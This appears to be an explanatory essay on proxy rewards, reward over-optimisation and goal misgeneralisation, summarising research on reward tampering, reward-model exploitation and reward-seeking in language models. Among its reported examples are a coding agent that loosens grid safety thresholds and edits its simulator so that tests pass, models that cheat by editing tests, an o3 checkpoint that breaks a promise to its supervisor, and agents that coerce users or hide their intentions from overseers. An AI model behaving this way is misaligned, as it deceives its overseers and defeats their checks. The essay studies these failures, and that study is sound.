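A proxy signal is a measurable quantity that an agent uses in place of what people want. PATERN's touch and joint readings are an imperfect proxy for terrain preference, as the tulips showed. A proxy can work well while the agent only reads it, but it becomes less reliable once the agent chooses actions to raise the reading, because some of those actions may not help the operator.

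### An apricot on a plate

The article *Environmental goals* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, defines an environmental goal as a goal about the state of the world, not about what the agent's sensors report.

In the article's example, somebody wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a reward signal from an observer, who presses a button when they see an apricot there. As long as the observer presses the button exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put out apricots. But a more capable agent could instead make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change how the button affects the signal it receives, or take over the reward channel.

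These methods break different links in the chain from fruit to observer to button to signal, so fixing one link may not protect the others. A more careful observer would catch more fakes but would not prevent tampering with the wiring.

Arbital also proposes a toy version of the problem, which nobody had tested when the article was written. Hidden variables *E*<sub>1</sub> to *E*<sub>*n*</sub> describe the world, and *E*<sub>1</sub> is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. During training, the designers let the agent change only some of these variables, and within that range the reward *R* always equals *E*<sub>1</sub>. When they lift the restriction, the agent can change other variables that produce a reward more easily and without an apricot. The article predicts that an agent trained by standard methods would make apricots at first and later switch to the easier source of reward.

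One possible remedy is to train the agent not to tamper with the reward signal. The designers expand what the agent can do in stages, and for the first few stages a second signal, *Q*, indicates when it has faked a reward. They then switch *Q* off and check whether the agent still avoids faking rewards. Leaving *Q* on permanently would not solve the problem, because a capable enough agent could interfere with *Q* too.

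The other remedy is to use the statistics of causal models to define the goal as the hidden cause of the sensor data. In a remark in the article, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the first remedy easier to try but rather ad hoc. With the first remedy, an agent might learn only that it should not tamper with the button. Yudkowsky is more hopeful that an agent with the causal goal would keep producing apricots if somebody else tampered with the button.

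### Scoring plans instead of predicting rewards

The AI researcher Abram Demski compares three agent designs in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A standard reinforcement-learning agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it. If taping down its reward button would produce a steady reward, this agent has a reason to tape it down. Researchers call this wireheading.

An observation-utility agent scores each predicted future with its current utility function, instead of predicting what its reward channel will report later. Suppose that function gives 10 to a plate with an apricot and 0 to an empty plate. If the agent considers taping down its reward button, it predicts an empty plate and scores that future 0, so it gains nothing by interfering with the reward channel.

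But someone still has to supply the utility function. If it scores camera images, a photograph of an apricot held in front of the lens may score as high as a real apricot. If it measures how much a person likes the plan, the agent may be able to raise the score by deceiving or manipulating that person. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading and calls the taped button the easy problem.

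An approval-directed agent chooses, at each step, the action a person would most approve of. It doesn't plan ahead to maximize approval, so it has no reason to manipulate the person now in order to please them later. Demski sees two main difficulties. The agent's learned model of the person's judgement may be wrong, and an agent that doesn't plan ahead may be much less capable than one that does. The first is a case of the value generalization problem, since the agent must predict approval of actions that nobody has judged.

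Demski draws a loose parallel with teaching an agent to build bridges. The designers could train a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building in camera images, but the agent could then fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building to its own camera. The designers could add examples with television screens and label them as failures, but they could not think of every trick in advance.

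Alternatively, the agent could first learn a model of the physical world, and the classifier could judge the state of that model instead of the images. A video of a bridge would then not fool the classifier, because the model would contain a screen and no bridge. But another rule always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one: a bridge is whatever the trainers labelled as a bridge for this particular system. More examples can't rule out this second rule, because the trainers would have to give the same example two labels.

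Demski's last suggestion is to ask people about imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges. The two rules disagree about those worlds, so people's answers would distinguish the rules. But people could answer only if someone could explain what the agent's model contained, which is itself a difficult problem.

### Why acting is harder than predicting

Suppose the delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes. For 999 of them, the operator's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the proxy signal matches them exactly. The last route crosses the tulip bed and has a utility of −10, but the signal gives it 15, which is 25 too high. The average error is 25/1,000 = 0.025.

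On average, this signal predicts the utility of a random route very accurately. But a robot that takes the route with the highest reading will cross the tulips whenever that route is available. This happens 0.2% of the time if the robot chooses between two random routes, 10% of the time if it chooses among 100, and always if all 1,000 are available. With 100 routes, the operator gets about 20 less utility from each crossing than from the best alternative, so the average loss is about 2, or eighty times the signal's average error.

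If the signal instead overrates every route by 25, the average error is a thousand times larger, but the robot always chooses correctly because the order of the routes hasn't changed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to argue that the size of a proxy's errors matters less than how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

A short calculation shows when a small training error does guarantee good choices. Let *x*<sub>pick</sub> be the case with the highest predicted utility and *x*<sub>best</sub> the case that is really best. The difference between their true utilities is the agent's regret. Since the agent preferred *x*<sub>pick</sub>, the regret can be no larger than the prediction errors on these two cases added together. If the average training error is *ε* and every case made up at least a share *p* of the training data,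 then

$$u(x_{\text{best}}) - u(x_{\text{pick}}) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

For the 1,000 routes, *ε*/*p* is 0.025/0.001 = 25, and the actual regret is 20. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. With a million equally common routes, it would have to be a millionth or less. If training left out a case that the agent can reach, *p* is zero and even a perfect training score gives no guarantee about regret. The Lipschitz condition could still limit the error on that case, but only if a known case is nearby.

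Random noise causes a milder problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true value *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true value of a case with reading *r* is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

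With equal variances, a case with a signal reading of 4 has an average value of 2. Higher readings are still better on average, so further optimisation does no harm.

The true value can fall as the reading rises only if the errors are concentrated among the highest readings. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen when optimisation moves an agent outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

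### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when the optimiser is very capable. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve, but the risk of a serious blackout rises.

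Their model compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and stays there. An agent that understands the world and optimises an unrelated objective may do far worse. Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*<sup>†</sup>, set somewhere between these two levels. They prove that a proxy can keep a perfect optimiser above the threshold only if

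$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D\!\left(V^{\dagger} \,\middle\|\, \bar{V} + \tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy *r̂* carries about the designer's true reward *r*\*. *V̄* and *σ̄* are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best unrelated objective. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. The attainability *p*<sub>att</sub> is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

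Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the other value is 0.01, which makes *D* about 2.3 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about any particular outcome, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 billion bits. Each time a person says which of two outcomes is better, they supply at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of answers.

The theorem has strong conditions: the designer fixes the proxy in advance, the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve, and the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another. The last condition rules out generalisation, since an agent that learned that concrete is good could infer nothing from this about pebbles.

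Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption in a second theorem, which groups outcomes that have the same reward and assumes only that different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *p*<sub>att</sub> becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this hardly helps, at least in a deterministic world where either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

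That assumption is doubtful for ordinary tasks. The robot can't reproduce one exact sequence of footsteps and camera images, but it can usually arrive by some route that avoids the tulips. If those arrivals are grouped into one outcome that the robot can reach with probability 0.9, the bound falls from billions of bits to about 2.6. So the theorem is a reason for alarm about agents whose outcomes are hard to group in a way that matches what people want, but it is much less relevant to delivery robots.

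Their third theorem is more encouraging. It proves that some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will do better than the ignorant agent however little information the designer can convey, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not show how to find this safe amount of optimisation.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Most measurements of the gap between a signal and what people want come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Because the reward model is a proxy for what people want, its score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

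Measuring this with people would take a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues put a large "gold" reward model in their place. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised against each proxy and recorded what happened to the gold score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original's, the gold scores followed

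$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for instance, best-of-*n* does best at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. By *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Proxy reward models were more robust when they were larger or trained on more data. The gold model was only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiments could not detect ways a language model might score well with the gold model but disappoint people.

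Newer experiments show the same gap, though the gold score doesn't always fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards from a grading checklist. The model's gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

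Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) saw a plateau instead in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built from the same families. The reward models all learned from the same pool of preference data, and the researchers matched them for accuracy. The table shows how much of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, and how the models answered two sets of test questions.

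| Model | Reward model | Gain without gold backing | Ordinary factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, before training | – | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | – | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

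The Qwen and Llama reward models were trained on the same data and were equally accurate, but neither could check facts, and their errors led to nearly opposite faults in the models trained on them. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so models trained on it invented studies, laws and towns. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, so models trained on it explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

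A third fault didn't grow. Both proxy reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it repeated a user's mistaken suggestion. This was an error, since the gold models gave such answers lower scores, but it created no pressure during training to increase the behaviour. This fits the argument about constant errors, since optimisation exploits an error only if the error makes one option look better than another.

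Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a penalty that kept each model close to its starting point. Their models had only one to two billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

### More data and fresh feedback

More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain not matched by a gain in the gold-standard score fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

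Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain Δ that any method can extract from *M* comparisons:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

Here *σ* is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow, and *q* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they carry no information about any other answer because the model treats the rewards as independent. The logarithm appears because the best of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution lies at most about *σ*√(2 ln *N*) above the mean. With *q* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

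They tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it closely fitted the best achievable gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The formula also implies a stopping rule, which is that developers should let *K* grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because beyond that point they are optimising against the proxy's mistakes.

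Developers can also keep correcting the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add *βd* ln *k* to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

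Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, with a much stronger language model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores gave the largest achievable improvement. Training on an uncorrected proxy achieved 8% of that improvement before over-optimisation set in.

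The researchers then updated the proxy at intervals with new judgements from the expert. When the proxy learned only from the expert's scores, the story-writer began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. When the proxy learned from the same number of judgements but with the expert's written reasoning included, the story-writer recovered the whole improvement with a third as many expert judgements as direct training needed. In a smaller experiment, using only the written criticism worked as well as using both criticism and scores.

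Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between proxy and expert scores. Even when it started out positive, it tended to fall during training, and the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. They ran each method only once or twice, and the expert was a language model, which could give far more feedback than most people would.

Occasional checks can help without any update to the proxy. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score replaced the proxy score for a random sample of answers, and the model received a penalty for any that the proxy had overrated by too much. With 20% of answers checked and a small penalty, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% with no checks. Penalizing long answers, a common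 remedy, made the result worse.

### Heart rates, step counts and user feedback

In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They propose basing rewards on signals of this kind, which measure quantities in the world such as costs, exam results, sales or energy use.

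Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing one such signal would not reliably do what users want. They suggest that a neural network could select and combine signals to suit each user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who asked to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning, and correct the reward when it went wrong.

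Silver defended the idea in a podcast, using the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He argued that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course long before that. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

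The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but he thinks the proposed rewards would make it dangerous. A capable agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, and improve the Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner.

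Byrnes thinks user feedback doesn't remove the problem, because a satisfaction report is also a signal, like the button in the apricot problem. An agent rewarded for satisfied users could coerce them into giving good ratings. If the reward depended on signs of happiness and distress, the agent could manipulate those signs directly.

Byrnes considers the adjustable reward separately. Suppose the network sets the weights on 100 signals. If every combination of weights would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them can't help. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that every combination is dangerous. Byrnes supports this premise with examples and a challenge to readers to write down a reward that he can't find a way to exploit. The premise is most plausible for an agent with very wide powers. A fitness app that can only send reminders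 can't drug anyone, and a reward based on steps and sleep might serve its users quite well.

The disagreement is largely about whether developers will correct a misbehaving agent in time. Byrnes accepts that they can now switch it off, change its reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. He says that rewarding only short-term results might reduce this danger, but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

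The evidence on over-optimisation gives each side some support. Ye and Benton showed that regular correction can keep a proxy useful, as Silver and Sutton hope. But written criticism worked in that experiment, while bare scores failed within 200 steps, and a satisfaction rating looks more like a bare score. Marklund and colleagues list continual feedback among the promising remedies, though their theorems assume a fixed proxy and so don't cover it. Ye and Benton's story-writing model could influence its expert only through its stories, so the experiment could not test an agent that interferes with the people correcting it.

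A commenter on the essay suggested that developers may have to solve the problem of exploited rewards anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that companies would probably soon fix existing models' dishonesty by ordinary means, but that he was worried about later agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Fixing today's models would therefore be weak evidence against his prediction, which is hard to test safely before such agents exist.

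## Different goals that fit the same training cases

An agent may learn a goal that nobody intended even from a correct reward, because several goals can earn the same reward in every training case. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent competently pursues such a goal in new situations. Correcting the reward whenever it goes wrong, as Silver and Sutton hope to do, may therefore not be enough.

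### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, agents tended to run skilfully to the end of the level and miss the coin.

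"Collect the coin", "reach the end of the level" and "keep going right" all describe the successful runs in training, so the rewards contained no evidence for one over the others. Here, "goal" refers only to the agent's behaviour, not to anything the network may represent internally.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from incompetence and from training on the wrong reward. Suppose a company trains the delivery robot on a street where every customer happens to have a red door, and rewards it for each parcel left at the right address. On a new street, the robot might fall down the steps because it is incompetent. If it instead carries every parcel safely to the nearest red door, whoever lives there, it has misgeneralised its goal. A robot rewarded for barcode scans instead of deliveries might scan the parcels at the kerb and leave, because the company chose the wrong reward.

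One can tell a wrong reward from a misgeneralised goal by applying the original reward to the new behaviour. Scanning at the kerb would still earn full reward under the company's faulty rule, whereas leaving a parcel at a stranger's red door would earn nothing under the correct one. The CoinRun agent also earns nothing under its training reward when it runs past the coin.

Incompetence can be harder to rule out. An agent that misses a coin on a high ledge may not know how to jump there. Collecting a coin also doesn't prove that the agent was trying to get it, since an agent running to the end of the level will bump into some coins on the way.

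The obvious remedy is to vary the training cases. The researchers trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the agents misgeneralised less as the share of such levels rose. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), modest variation was enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

Varied training cases help only if the candidate goals call for different behaviour in some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent misgeneralised after training for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so another million levels of the same kind would not have shown whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

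### Mazes, crosses and diamonds

The training cases can't determine which of the goals that fit them an agent will learn, for the same reason that they can't determine a similarity measure, but the agent's architecture and training history might. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that had to find an object in a small maze.

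Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with randomly placed walls. The agent saw it as a colour image and moved one square at a time, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, and it stayed the same throughout a training stage of three million steps. An agent trained on red crosses could therefore succeed by pursuing anything red, any cross, or only red crosses.

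Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which produced 96 more agents and 108 in all. For testing, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if any.

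Training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences between objects. To test whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chooses between two objects by the Bradley–Terry model, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used for people's answers. In this model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so only some combinations of choice rates are possible. If an agent picks a blue cross over a red ring 69% of the time, the blue cross must score about 0.8 higher. If it picks the red ring over a black plus 71% of the time, the red ring must score about 0.9 higher. The blue cross then scores about 1.7 higher than the black plus, so the agent should pick it over the black plus about 85% of the time. Random or circular preferences would not fit this pattern.

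The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that were not near ties, a figure that also covers agents from a second set of experiments, described below. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences about objects they had never had to compare, including some with colours and shapes they had never seen.

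These preferences usually followed shape more than colour, which matches earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network the agents used. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

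Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature but produced a weaker preference than usual for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

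### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze are

$$v = \phi \cdot S w, \qquad P(\text{reach}) = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

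where *φ* lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The matrix *S* determines how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the others.

The simulation repeatedly adjusts *w* to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. An extra term with strength *τ* limits the value's growth, so it settles at 1/*τ*. The researchers' fitted value of *τ* is about 0.70, so a fully trained goal has a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching it.

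A simplified version shows why the order of training matters. Suppose every feature learns at the same rate, no feature affects another, all values start at zero, and each stage stops when its goal's two features add up to 1.4. Each stage then raises both features by half the amount needed to reach that total.

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
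| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.70 when the agent first meets a red cross, so training has only 0.70 left to add, and the cross gets half of that. Reversing the stages swaps the values of crosses and diamonds. In the last row the goals share nothing, so the second stage doesn't change the values learned in the first. Brown and Young compare their model to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

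The fitted version also includes a similarity measure. If all values start at zero, training on a goal *φ* gives another object *φ′* this fraction of the goal's value:

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi}{\phi \cdot S S^{T} \phi}$$

For an agent trained on red crosses, the fitted value of a blue cross is about 63% of the goal's value, and that of a red ring is about 25%. Each differs from a red cross in one feature, so a measure that only counted differing features would give them the same value. For an agent trained on red diamonds, the fitted value is about 42% for a blue diamond and about 47% for a red ring, which is consistent with that agent's preference for red.

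To test the method, Brown and Young added a worthless second object to some of the training mazes and trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. They compared the full method with simpler versions. The scores below are average KL divergences between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each version to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

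| Method | All agents | From one stage to two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignoring effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treating all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near ties. That fell to 79.0% when the researchers considered only the agent's choice between the two objects, excluding mazes where it reached neither. Some of the method's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything at all.

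Earlier training matters, because using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters less than the individual examples suggest, since ignoring it barely changes the overall score. The predictions could still be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices achieve 0.092. However, those scores require thousands of numbers where the full method uses 57, and they can't predict an untested agent's behaviour.

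The maze experiments show that agents with the same final goal and similar success can have different preferences about new objects, and that their history makes those preferences partly predictable. These particular preferences probably won't carry over to other systems. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each agent and no more than two stages. Their objects also divided neatly into colours and shapes, which made it possible to add up the value of each feature, whereas the features of a goal like "help the customer" are much less clear.

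### Pleasing the grader

A language model in reinforcement learning receives its reward from a grader, an automated process that scores its answers. If the grader rewards what the user wants, then "do what the user wants" and "do whatever the grader rewards" both fit the training cases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

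The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, needed cases in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The documents described what people and graders wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

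If a model learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be doing so because it inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, while the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed only users' preferences, the second copy would use double quotes more often than the first.

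Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three harmless coding style choices where the grader's preference conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with what an invented EU law required. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks, and results were mixed on some others.

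In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that required that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

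The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing it only under the first belief would have given a very misleading impression of its honesty.

The method had passed some checks on models whose goals the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified each correctly on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that model's training was too weak to overcome its existing habits. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After that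 training, the average gap in the grader's favour had risen from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 result comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the invented documents didn't work well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

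Even a clear result is consistent with several goals. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a wider family of motivations that carry different risks, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. These motivations might all produce the same gap in a test that only sets the grader against somebody else.

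### Whether more varied training helps

The CoinRun experiments support the usual advice to diversify the training cases, since moving the coin makes running to the end of the level a bad strategy. But correctly guessing what earns reward is a good strategy in any training case, so Højmark and colleagues expect that simply broadening the training data won't remove reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

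If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 chances to improve. If the same practice is spread over 100 tasks, each task's own trick gets only 10 chances, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, may still get all 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to outcompete the task-specific tricks.

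This argument holds only if reward-seeking earns more reward than the alternatives, at least at first, and carries over from task to task more easily. The tricks in the example don't carry over at all, but working out what the user wants and doing it might carry over just as well as working out what the grader will reward. More varied tasks would then favour both strategies over narrow tricks, and which one the model learns would depend on something else, such as how often the grader rewards work that a user would reject. More variety may therefore replace many narrow mistakes with one general strategy, which could be the intended one.

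The starting point matters as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its researchers predicted which behaviours would spread when they trained a language model with reinforcement learning. In their account, each batch of training changes the weight of a behaviour by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where *π* is the share of the model's attempts that include the behaviour, *Ā* is how much better than average those attempts score, and *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.1 units of *κη*. One that appears in 1% of attempts gains only 0.01, even with an advantage of 1. Predictions that combined prevalence and advantage were more accurate than those based on the starting model alone.

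A rare habit of reasoning about the grader should therefore spread slowly at first, even if it earns high reward, and faster as it becomes common. If so, developers have some reason to look for it early and to fix graders that reward bad work, since both would slow its growth.

Højmark and colleagues followed one run over time and vigji compared a model before and after training, so neither tested whether variety itself promotes reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to test the hypothesis. The evidence that variety helps is more direct, but it comes from a platform game whose agents could not reason about graders. The company should still follow the usual advice and train its delivery robot on streets with doors of many colours, because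 the robot could realistically learn to follow red doors but not to reason about its grader. A language model capable of such reasoning needs both varied training and tests like the one with the promises.

### Keeping several candidate goals

Designers can have the agent keep several goals that fit the training cases and look for cases that distinguish them, instead of hoping that training selects the right one. This is part of a wider task that Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept such as "coin" or "happy customer" from the situations that defined it to new ones.

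An agent with a list of candidate goals can sometimes avoid choosing between them. In CoinRun, it could run to the end of the level and then, if the layout allows, go back for the coin. It would have to do this in that order because collecting the coin ends the level. The delivery robot can't do the same, since each parcel can go to only one house. But it can recognise that "the right address" and "the red door" now refer to different houses, and it could learn which to follow by asking the company one question. If each yes-or-no question divides the remaining candidates evenly, three questions are enough to pick one of eight.

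*CoinRun* tested an agent built on ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent trained on ordinary levels, then kept learning in levels where the coin was in a different place, but received no information about rewards in those levels. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal, the coin.

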